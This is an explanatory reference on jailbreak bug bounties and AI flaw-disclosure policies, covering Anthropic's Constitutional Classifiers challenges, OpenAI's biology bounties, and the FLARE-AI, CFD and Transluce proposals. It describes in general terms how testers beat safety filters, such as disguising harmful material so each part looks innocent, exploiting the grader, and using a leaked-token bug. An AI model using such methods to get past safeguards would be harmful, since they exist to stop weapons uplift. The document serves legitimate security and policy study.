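The most practical argument for excluding jailbreaks is the time triage takes. Anyone with an account can try to write a jailbreak, and somebody has to check each report. If 10,000 users each sent one report and each check took 15 minutes, the work would take 2,500 hours, more than a year for one employee. The curl team struggled with far fewer reports. But OpenAI has much more money than curl and sells tools that can help sort reports, so this argument is stronger for a small vendor.

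Impact is also hard to demonstrate. A finder can show that an agent leaked data from a test account, but it is much harder to show that an answer about making a poison would have helped a poisoner, and the finder shouldn't test the instructions. The vendor needs expert review to tell whether such an answer is dangerous or only sounds right but is wrong.

Paying for a single jailbreak can also buy little security. Satiro's $4,660 bounty helped remove a flaw from curl permanently, but if a model has 1,000 equally easy jailbreaks, a vendor that pays for one and blocks it leaves an attacker with 999. This argument weakens as jailbreaks become scarcer, and when government experts need seven hours to find one, a single report may be worth a lot. OpenAI evidently considers some reports worth that much, because it offers up to $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak in a programme whose participants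 must sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*.

Critics of excluding jailbreaks from bounties object that finders with no private channel will post their jailbreaks on social media. The 96 vendors without any contact address do lack such a channel. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft provide somewhere to send a jailbreak, but their public programmes don't offer the money, credit or agreed publication date that finders usually get for staying silent. A finder therefore gives up little by posting the jailbreak.

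It is harder to say how many posts a bounty would prevent. Jailbreaks were already spreading on social media after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, months before OpenAI launched a bounty program that excluded them. Some people post jailbreaks for fun or to gain followers, and might do so no matter how much OpenAI paid. Piao and colleagues did not interview people who find jailbreaks, but they recommend that someone do so.

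Even if few finders would change their behaviour, it is odd that the present rules give them the clearest reasons to keep quiet about flaws that OpenAI can repair, and much weaker reasons to keep quiet about jailbreaks. OpenAI may never fully repair the jailbreaks, and publishing them can do more lasting damage.

Vendors could reduce this problem without paying for every jailbreak. They could tell finders whether a report was new, whether they planned a mitigation, and which details they would like kept private. Proposals such as FLARE-AI would also open a shared channel for flaws that bounties exclude. OpenAI already aims to acknowledge security reports within three business days. Acknowledging jailbreak reports as quickly would take staff time but wouldn't require a fix.

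## Invitation-only jailbreak bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's public bounties exclude jailbreaks because a single report rarely leads to a specific fix. In private programmes, though, OpenAI and Anthropic both offer tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak, usually one method that gets a model to answer every question on a list about biological or chemical weapons. Participants apply for a place and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company can use their findings to strengthen its safeguards, but participants need its permission to publish them, and usually no advisory follows.

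### Who gets in and what counts as success

Anthropic announced its programme on 8 August 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic had already run an invitation-only bounty for its released models through HackerOne, and the new programme gave participants access to unreleased safeguards. It offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*.

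When testers get early access to an unreleased safeguard, a jailbreak they find endangers nobody yet, and the developer can still redesign the safeguard. The curl flaw, by contrast, was already on billions of devices when Jay Satiro reported it.

To test whether a jailbreak is universal, the company gives all participants the same forbidden questions and counts how many the model answers. This avoids much of the argument over impact that makes jailbreaks hard to handle in a public bounty, because the company has decided in advance which answers would worry it. But the list is only a sample, so a jailbreak that works on every question on it might still fail on other questions a weapon-maker would ask.

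For the first round, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. It chose them for their available time, experience attacking AI systems and "demonstrated ethical judgment". Vetting reduces the number of poor reports and the risk that a participant will misuse a jailbreak, but it may select people who think differently from a real attacker.

### The first test of Constitutional Classifiers

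The safeguards under test were Constitutional Classifiers, two filters that are language models. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the chatbot's answer as it is written and can cut it off. Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It then has a model generate many examples of each kind and trains the filters on them. If participants find a new kind of attack, Anthropic can add examples of it and retrain the filters without retraining the chatbot.

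*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported the results of the first round, which lasted about two months. Participants had to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten CBRN questions. The researchers counted 183 people as active, meaning that they had sent at least 15 queries and the filters had blocked them at least three times. They estimated from usage logs and a survey that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They warned that the estimate could be too high because it relied partly on self-reported hours.

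To score answers, the team made a checklist of the important points in answers from a model without safeguards. Another language model then counted how many of those points each participant's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For most of the programme, participants could learn which of their answers had passed and try once more.

Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine passed on at least seven of the ten questions, and none passed on all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports.

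Whether those nine reports count as failures depends on the definition of a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues defined it as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a field. A later Anthropic paper describes that definition as requiring only "a majority", which seven out of ten would satisfy. The researchers had a fair reason not to be too alarmed by the nine reports, since many high-scoring answers seemed much less useful than their scores suggested. Participants had often succeeded by exploiting the scoring method instead of defeating the filters.

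One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an ordinary software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Bounties normally pay for discrete bugs of this kind.

The strongest objection to the result is that the tested system was unusable, because its filters refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Many hours of skilled work did not produce a complete jailbreak of this very strict system, but one that people would pay to use might have been easier to break.

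The rewards may also have been too small to attract the best attacks. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for survey responses. The remaining $92,000 is about $19 per estimated hour of work, and many participants presumably earned nothing. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that participants paid for half the detail might have found more powerful attacks with a better incentive.

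The researchers also used the results to estimate how much the filters would hinder someone following a long scientific process. They took the best participant's result of six out of ten as a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all N steps is 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They called the model illustrative, and its independence assumption favours the defence, because an attacker who fails at one step can rephrase the question or look up that step elsewhere.

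### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. By then it had developed more practical filters, which in its own tests added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic and still blocked more than 95% of artificially generated jailbreaks.

According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 13,960 people tried the challenge. The company based its main figures on the 339 who passed at least one question, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It considered a second participant's jailbreak borderline, because the participant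 had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method for several questions. The other two participants' jailbreaks did not meet its criteria.

On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass every question and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid $55,000 in total because it also rewarded the two finishers who had won neither prize.

The challenge proved that the filters could be beaten, a possibility that a bounty with no winner could not rule out. It is weaker evidence of how often real attackers would succeed. Participants had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone planning a poisoning would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered the filters and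 retrained them when somebody got through.

This round ended more like an ordinary disclosure than any other. Anthropic published the results, the general types of attack that worked and the winners' names within eight days of the close, but left out the winning prompts. It said it would use the findings in future versions but gave no date by which the winning jailbreak would stop working.

### Later rounds, and a defence that held

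Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced another invitation-only round that May, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 22 May Anthropic moved the participants to a programme for its new model, Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of publicly posted universal jailbreaks for biological threats, such as those on social media.

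*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how four successive systems did against participants. The first still used separate filters for the question and the answer, and participants had learned to disguise harmful material so that each part looked innocent by itself. The second used a single filter that read the answer together with the question. The third saved money by running a cheap filter on everything and a better one only on suspicious exchanges. In the fourth, the cheap filter used the chatbot's internal calculations, which the computer had to perform anyway.

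In the table, a high-risk jailbreak gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, and a universal one gets it to answer all eight.

| System | Queries from participants | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap filter, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
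| Version built for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The last system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, flagged 0.05% of queries in a trial on ordinary traffic in December 2025, so the main objection to the first round no longer applied. It also needed about 3.5% as much compute as the separate filters. This is good evidence that a strong defence can leave a chatbot useful.

The evidence that each system was safer than the one before is weaker, because the numbers are small. If the fourth system had been as vulnerable per query as the third, participants would have found 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the first system's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. However, the low counts are somewhat more impressive because participants in the last two tests had more help, including sample questions with their checklists,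 and the top reward had risen to $35,000.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the fourth system without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find such jailbreaks at a steady average rate, that rate is unlikely to be higher than one per 580 hours, because at one per 580 hours a test of this length would find none only 5% of the time. A rate of one per 1,000 hours is still quite possible, and a well-funded group could pay for that much work.

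Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the third system, but Cunningham and colleagues disclosed in a footnote that experts outside the bounty had found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. A reader who saw only the bounty result could have concluded that none existed.

Even a successful jailbreak may give an attacker worse answers. The researchers tested two methods of disguising requests on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. They did not find this very reassuring, because the large gap between the methods suggested that attackers could look for others that reduced accuracy less.

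Anthropic now runs the programme continuously and accepts applications at any time. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lists rewards of up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its current filters. These safeguards already protect the public, so participants can no longer assume that a jailbreak is harmless until release.

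### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025. It covered ChatGPT agent, an already released version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in attacking AI systems, in security, or in chemical and biological risk. OpenAI contacted a list of trusted testers directly, and others had to apply with a brief record of their work and a 150-word plan. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer for GPT-5 that September, adding the condition that the jailbreak must not trigger OpenAI's moderation.

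| Model | Testing began | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 29 July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | 16 September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Not stated | $50,000 |

OpenAI's test was narrower than Anthropic's. Participants had to use a single prompt, in a new chat, to get the model to answer every question, while Anthropic's first round let them build up to a request over a long conversation. Someone who needed a different prompt for each question would fail OpenAI's main test but might still get everything a weapon-maker wanted. To cover this case, OpenAI's two 2025 rounds offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten questions answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* had no such fixed prize, though OpenAI could pay smaller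 amounts for partial success.

In the first three rounds, only the first person to succeed was promised the full reward. This limits OpenAI's costs, but it gives everyone else less reason to continue once there is a winner, even though a second jailbreak may expose a different weakness. Anthropic's current offer applies to each new universal jailbreak.

The GPT-5.5 round was also limited to the model in the desktop version of Codex, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, so a jailbreak that worked only through another product would not have qualified.

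In July 2026, OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026). It didn't explain the increase. Universal jailbreaks might have become harder to find, or too few skilled people might have been applying. The announcement also omitted how many people had taken part in the earlier rounds and whether any had won. In late October, the programme's page still listed GPT-5.6 as the model in scope, although OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Participants may have known more than the public, because OpenAI had promised to tell them about changes in scope.

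The NDA in the first three rounds covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Read literally, it stops participants from revealing even that they reported something and received no reply. Applicants for the permanent programme must also sign an NDA.

### What the public sees in a system card

OpenAI describes its safeguards in system cards, which report on a model's abilities, risks and testing. The GPT-5.5 card has a subsection on the biology bounty. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported using over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Without the number of jailbreaks found, readers can't tell whether the search made the model hard to break.

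OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detail on what happens to old jailbreaks. OpenAI checks that the new model resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, much as software engineers rerun old tests to check that a bug hasn't returned. The company also tested Astra on attacks generated by other AI models. Half came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned to recognise the test.

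However, unlike an advisory, which covers one flaw, a system card covers a whole model. A participant who reported a GPT-5 jailbreak can't tell from a general statement about regression tests whether OpenAI's tests include that jailbreak.

These programmes work much like ordinary disclosure up to the payment and any change to the filters, but they don't lead to an agreed publication date. Anthropic's terms prohibit participants from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without express permission. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but not which models they tested or who else took part. Anthropic may share or publish anything participants submit, indefinitely.

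Anthropic has used that freedom to publish types of attack, though not individual reports. *Constitutional Classifiers++* explained in general terms how participants had beaten the separate filters, gave invented examples, and described the new filter that made such attacks harder. This resembles an advisory for a class of flaws, issued once a mitigation was available. But Anthropic chose what to include and when to publish, and the finders had no deadline to hold it to.

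### Is the silence justified?

Secrecy is better justified here than in most bug bounties. A universal jailbreak for weapons questions could help someone without expertise through many steps of a process they couldn't otherwise complete. Anthropic has reason to keep a jailbreak secret even after fixing it, because a variant may get past the filter or the original may work on another company's model.

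That reason applies to the method, but the NDAs also cover details that would not help anyone make a weapon, such as the date of a report, the number of questions it answered and the time the company took to respond. Sharma and colleagues described even the ten questions in their first round as "non-infohazardous", meaning that knowing them is not dangerous in itself. Hiding the questions mainly protects the test, because participants who knew them in advance could prepare answers to those questions alone.

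The NDAs also make it hard for outsiders to check Anthropic's decisions. The company has sole discretion over whether to reward a jailbreak. In the public challenge, it ruled that two of the four complete sets of answers did not come from universal jailbreaks, and it found that rerunning its automatic grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of submissions. These decisions may all have been reasonable, but under the current terms, a participant who disagreed with one could not show the jailbreak to an independent expert without Anthropic's consent. The curl project publishes rejected reports partly so that outsiders can catch mistaken rejections.

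Government institutes and other specialists do some of this checking. Cunningham and colleagues thanked the UK's AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system. The footnote about the third system shows how useful outside experts can be, but it omits how many jailbreaks they found and whether the next version stopped them.

Other companies may also learn less. If a participant finds that a jailbreak of Claude also works on ChatGPT, Anthropic's terms appear to prevent them from reporting it to OpenAI without permission, even through OpenAI's own confidential bounty. Anthropic could pass on the warning itself, as it did in 2024 with a jailbreak that its own staff had found. Letting finders report privately to every affected developer would add little risk, because those developers already handle similar secrets.

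The effect of having no deadline is less clear. A company that pays $35,000 for a jailbreak presumably intends to act on it, and Anthropic's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards for its more capable models. But stricter filters also refuse more legitimate questions, which drives customers away. A company might reasonably leave a jailbreak partly open to avoid refusing questions from thousands of biology students, and the finder and the public might not learn of that decision.

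Anthropic could publish more about jailbreaks without revealing how they work, as it already does for secret software flaws in a public ledger. A similar ledger for jailbreaks could record how many questions each one got the model to answer and when Anthropic last tested whether it still worked, while the prompts stayed secret permanently.

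## Disclosure rules written for AI flaws: FLARE-AI, Transluce and earlier proposals

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves whether a submission to their private bounties counts as a universal jailbreak, which other companies to tell about it, and whether to ever tell the public. Since 2024, several groups have proposed rules that would take some of those decisions away from developers. The earliest proposal deals mostly with what counts as a flaw, and the later ones with who should be told and when.

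### Judging a model by its own documentation

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that attackers can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argued that this leaves out much of what goes wrong with AI. A model that gives biased answers may leak no data and keep running. People also expect a model to make some mistakes. A spam filter that misses one email is working normally, and even thousands of missed emails may mean only that it needs its next scheduled retraining. A report is useful when it describes an easy way to get around the filter.

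Their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD), keeps the private report to the vendor but measures the model against its own documentation. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The vendor states both in a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. The intent is the model's purpose, with measurable targets where possible. The scope lists known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix within the next year.

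Suppose a vendor promises, as in one of their examples, that its malware detector misses no more than one malicious file in ten. A finder who submits 20 missed files hasn't shown that the vendor broke this promise, because it allows for some misses. A finder who tests 200 randomly chosen malicious files and sees the detector miss 40 has a good case, since a detector that met the promised rate would miss about 20 and almost never as many as 40. The finder doesn't have to show that anyone can repair the detector, whereas OpenAI's public bounties accept a safety problem only if a discrete set of steps could address it.

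The weakness of this standard is that the vendor writes the promise, so a vendor that promises very little has very few flaws under it. For example, one of the template scope statements Cattell and colleagues offer is that a language model has no protections, so prompt injections are out of scope. They noticed the problem when the French company Mistral published a model card that was too sparse to judge reports against.

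Their remedy is a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose becomes part of the card, even if the vendor never intended it. They don't specify the threshold, which would be hard to apply to a hosted model without the vendor's help because the vendor holds the usage records.

A vendor can reject a report because the examples don't show what the finder claims, the behaviour is out of scope, or the finder picked an unrepresentative sample. The finder can then appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the vendor doesn't want to show the finder. Ordinary disclosure also has appeals, in the CVE programme and on bounty platforms, but they apply the CVE definition or the vendor's own bounty rules. Cattell and colleagues mention these appeals, so they slightly overstate the point when they write that a rejected finder in ordinary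 disclosure can only go public.

Accepted flaws would go into a public catalogue modelled on CVE. The system would also keep the finder's examples and rerun them on later versions of the model, in case retraining brings the flaw back. The proposal doesn't set a period for withholding a flaw from the public, though it cites the 90-day embargo on the ChatGPT extraction attack as good practice.

### The trial at DEF CON

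*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public trial of CFD in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The targets were OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a separate filter called WildGuard. The organisers gave OLMo a model card with claims the model could not meet, then offered $10,000 in bounties to people who could show where it fell short. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400.

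A report had to show a significant problem that contradicted the model card, and support it with evidence. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit only the failures.

Most participants were used to software bugs, where one working attack is enough. Many sent a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. The panel sent most reports back at the first check, usually because the participant had demonstrated a known weakness once instead of showing that the model failed systematically. To keep people interested, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, and 200 awards of $50 would have used up the whole fund. At the end of the first day, the panel stopped paying the smaller amount for jailbreaks.

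One security engineer objected to the early rejections and to the change, but he learned to assemble better evidence and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 awards. This is only one case, but it suggests that finders can learn a new standard of proof quickly if someone explains it to them. The panel explained it in person, which a company that takes reports through a web form can't do.

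A policy researcher at the event got OLMo to give legal advice, some of it invented. The panel responded by stating in the model card that OLMo was not for legal advice. Under CFD's definition this resolves the flaw, because the model's behavior no longer contradicts its model card, even though it still gives the same answers. A vendor can therefore close a flaw by promising less, which takes far less work than improving the model. McGregor and colleagues expect the new wording to make responsible users much less likely to repeat two known incidents in which lawyers submitted fictitious cases to courts. They did not test this, and the effect depends on lawyers reading model cards.

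The panel also found a problem in its own setup. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Participants didn't know about this arrangement, which made jailbreaks easier, so some of their reports were really about how the organisers had connected the filter. McGregor and colleagues concluded that the documentation has to describe the whole system, not just the model.

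Other reports required specialist knowledge, such as whether a chemical formula was dangerous, or a judgement about images that are taboo in one country and celebrated in another. The panel had lawyers and other experts to ask. The authors recommend that a company prohibit any use of its model for which it has no such experts.

The trial tested how finders write such reports and how a vendor judges them. It didn't test an embargo, because the event was public and McGregor and colleagues still regarded the timing of disclosure as an open question. It also provides little evidence about independent appeals, because the panel consisted of people from OLMo's developer and its safety partner, with volunteers who helped participants argue their case.

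### Sending one report to several developers

The next proposal dealt with flaws that affect more than one company. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarised the recommendations of a paper by 34 authors from AI research, security, law and policy. They argued that many researchers either don't report the flaws they find or report them to only one developer, although models from other companies often have the same flaws.

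They proposed a standard report that any developer could process. It would identify the system, the time, the policy the flaw violates and the steps to reproduce the flaw. For flaws in a model's answers, the finder would also state how often the bad answer appeared. Developers would offer safe harbor to researchers who follow the rules, since terms of service that forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection can make ordinary testing look like a breach. Developers would also pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws.

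The most ambitious recommendation was a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive reports and pass them to everyone who could act on them, such as model developers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would be told later, and for sensitive flaws the Center would set the length of the delay and consider requests to extend it. One body would therefore decide the order in which different audiences learn of a flaw, which no developer can do for its competitors.

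### What FLARE-AI does

FLARE-AI, the reporting system mentioned earlier as a possible route to CERT/CC, puts part of this plan into practice. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

The 12 systems had little in common. Their forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers said they needed to know the exact version of a model and whether the finder had used it through a website, a developer interface or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, which affects how urgently the recipient needs to act.

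Finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one. FLARE-AI compromises by requiring only six fields and showing others, up to about 30, when earlier answers make them relevant. The form has eight steps:

- It begins with three yes-or-no questions, which ask whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.
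- The finder then identifies the system and describes the flaw, its likely effects, the evidence and any plans to publish. Contact details are optional.
- The last step produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download it and do nothing more, or choose recipients from a list that includes AI developers, security agencies and public databases of AI failures.

FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the report, including the developer of any model the finder names. Developers can receive the full technical details while a public database receives only the parts meant for publication. The system doesn't normally keep a copy, so the finder controls where the report goes.

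Longpre and colleagues use the definition of a flaw given at the start of this reference, which is broader than CFD's. It covers breaches of implicit policies as well as stated ones, so a vendor can't rule out a report by leaving something out of its model card. But FLARE-AI has no panel to decide whether an implicit policy exists, so the recipient of a report can disagree that there is one.

### What has been built and what has been shown

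FLARE-AI has a working demonstration, and its code is open source. Several organisations helped design it and promised to connect their own systems. During the consultation, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. Their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who can't tell which model a product uses.

These sessions show that people can complete the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether it leads more people to report flaws, helps developers process reports faster, or gets flaws fixed sooner. A promise to connect is also weak evidence of how a developer will handle the reports it receives, and for some recipients FLARE-AI just emails their existing address.

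FLARE-AI does only part of what Longpre and Appel wanted from the Disclosure Coordination Center. It can send a report to many organisations, but it sets no embargo and publishes no advisory. The finder can state on the form that publication will follow within 30 days, for instance, but the system neither requires recipients to agree to that date nor notifies the public when it passes.

### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

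Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has rules about timing in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026. The policy covers flaws that Transluce's own researchers find, and it treats security vulnerabilities differently from "behavioral flaws".

Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could use it to cause concrete harm in the near future, and it has a specific, feasible technical fix. Transluce generally tells the developer about such a flaw first and publishes within 60 days, unless the two agree on a longer period and the developer is making a genuine effort. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

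For behavioral flaws such as flattery, manipulation, deception and hate speech, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any advance notice. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make one in time, and whether secrecy would protect anyone. If a chatbot encourages delusions, for example, an embargo would mostly protect the developer's reputation, because publication gives an attacker little help and may lead a worried parent to choose another product.

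Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but it requires a security vulnerability to have a feasible fix, and these jailbreaks often have no complete one. On a strict reading, a jailbreak that nobody could fix would count as a behavioral flaw. Transluce has no general commitment to warn developers about behavioral flaws, so the most dangerous jailbreaks would get less protection than those that are easy to fix.

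Transluce probably doesn't intend this, since it explicitly names universal jailbreaks. It may count a filter that blocks one method as a specific fix, even though the general weakness remains. That reading is sensible, but "fix" would then include what this reference calls a mitigation, and Transluce doesn't specify in its policy how well a filter must work for the flaw to count as fixed.

Transluce may withhold details that would mostly help attackers, which makes publishing on day 60 less dangerous. This matters especially when nobody can patch the system, as with open-weight models. Transluce may also withhold some attack prompts from the developer so that it can later test a repair on examples the developer hasn't seen. This is good practice, because a developer who had every prompt could block those prompts and nothing else.

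Transluce's other exception, which is harder to justify, is that it may refuse to give advance notice to developers that don't offer safe harbor or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to adopt better policies, but puts their users at risk if the details come out before the flaw is fixed. The exception could also apply to many companies, because most of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied didn't publicly promise safe harbor.

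### Rules for evaluators and for developers

Transluce wrote its disclosure policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems independently. AEF-1 requires evaluators that adopt it to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover. It places no duty on the companies that receive their reports.

SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people make biological weapons, helped write AEF-1 and has described how it applies the standard. It withholds dangerous details from its public reports, and decides what to withhold using an existing list of hazardous topics or advice from academics, civil society and governments. Developers see each report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't make it remove unfavourable results. When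 SecureBio removes something, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions. Participants in Anthropic's private bounty don't have comparable freedom over what they publish.

In 2025 the UK's NCSC and AI Security Institute proposed programmes for reporting safeguard bypasses, adapted from those that companies already run for software vulnerabilities. Their proposal is for developers, whereas AEF-1 is for evaluators. A developer that opened such a programme to everyone could give people who find jailbreaks a proper reply and an agreed publication date, which most of them don't get from a feedback form. The programme would still cover only that developer's products unless it also let finders warn competitors.

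### One jailbreak under three sets of rules

A hypothetical case shows how these rules differ. A researcher finds a universal jailbreak on company A's chatbot. It also works on chatbots from companies B and C, which she hasn't tested. A needs 75 days to add a filter that blocks most attempts. B would need 30 days, and C never answers messages.

In the table, day 0 is the day of the report. The ordinary rule is a strict 90-day deadline with full publication, which many software researchers use. The Transluce column assumes that Transluce found the flaw and treats it as a security vulnerability.

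| | Ordinary 90-day rule | Transluce's policy | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Full details on day 0 | Details on day 0, perhaps without some test prompts | Full report on day 0 |
| Companies B and C | Full details on day 90, with everyone else | Details early if Transluce suspects that they are affected and decides to tell them | Full report on day 0 if the finder selects them |
| Government agencies | Day 90, unless the finder contacts them | No stated rule | Report on day 0 if the finder selects them |
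| The public learns that the jailbreak exists | Day 90 | Usually by day 60, or later by agreement with A | No set date |
| The public learns how it works | Day 90 | Possibly never | No set date; the finder or a recipient decides |

Under the ordinary rule, A has its filter in place 15 days before publication. B learns of the problem when attackers do and needs another 30 days. C's users remain exposed to a published method indefinitely.

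Transluce's 60 days would end before A's filter is ready, but Transluce and A would probably agree to wait because A is working on it. If Transluce also warned B on day 0, B would have its filter by day 30. With FLARE-AI, B would be warned as early only if the researcher guessed that the jailbreak might work on other developers' models, because FLARE-AI suggests which developers to notify based on the models she names.

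FLARE-AI and Transluce's policy address different problems, so a finder could use both. FLARE-AI could deliver the report to all three companies, and the finder could follow Transluce's timetable. On day 0, the companies and a government institute would receive the prompts, and the institute could test whether the companies' filters worked. Businesses that build on the chatbots could then learn which products were affected and how seriously. By day 60, the public could learn that the jailbreak existed and which companies had responded, though the prompts could stay secret.

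Suppose, as before, that C's users suffer 1 unit of damage a day while the method is secret and 5 once it is public. Full publication on day 90 then leads to 1,465 units in the first year. If the finder instead reveals on day 60 only that the jailbreak exists, some attackers will start looking for it. If that raises the damage to 2 units a day, the first-year total is 670. Withholding the method leads to less damage than full publication as long as the announcement raises the daily rate to no more than about 4.6 units. For a simple jailbreak that anyone could guess from a short description, the rate might well get that high.

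The comparison changes if publishing the method finally makes C act. In the earlier example, full publication on day 90 followed by a good mitigation on day 150 led to 498 units, less than 670. Keeping the method secret is therefore better only if it doesn't remove C's main reason to respond.

### More reports, more recipients and no power to compel

All these proposals would increase the number of reports to review. The DEF CON panel treated each of its 200 reports, which covered one model over two days, as a small peer review. FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send and sends copies to several organisations, each of which may check the same flaw separately. Security researchers warned its designers that near-identical reports, with slightly different prompts, could flood the system. They suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings, but the published list of changes made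 after the consultation doesn't include it.

McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system so that companies can prioritize people whose earlier reports were accurate. This has worked for software bounties, but it is hard to combine with anonymous reports, which FLARE-AI allows to protect finders from retaliation. A standard report should still save engineers time if it includes the version and success rate they would otherwise have to ask for. But the curl project's experience suggests that better reports don't reduce the total work if many more arrive.

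Sending a report to more recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak during the embargo and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among ten recipients is about 18%. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting information about flaws in one place creates a target for attackers. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store, but every recipient still has its own copy. The risk is easiest to justify for recipients that can act on the details, such as developers whose systems have the same flaw, while a public database of AI failures doesn't need the jailbreak prompts.

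The hardest problem is what to do when a company doesn't respond. Even CERT/CC, which is much better known than FLARE-AI, got few formal statements from vendors for its 2025 note on two jailbreaks. A finder can usually threaten to publish, but the threat is weaker if companies know that the dangerous part will stay secret. They then risk only the embarrassment of being named in a report as having ignored a warning. That may be enough to get a response from a developer whose customers are large businesses, but probably not from one that few people have heard of.

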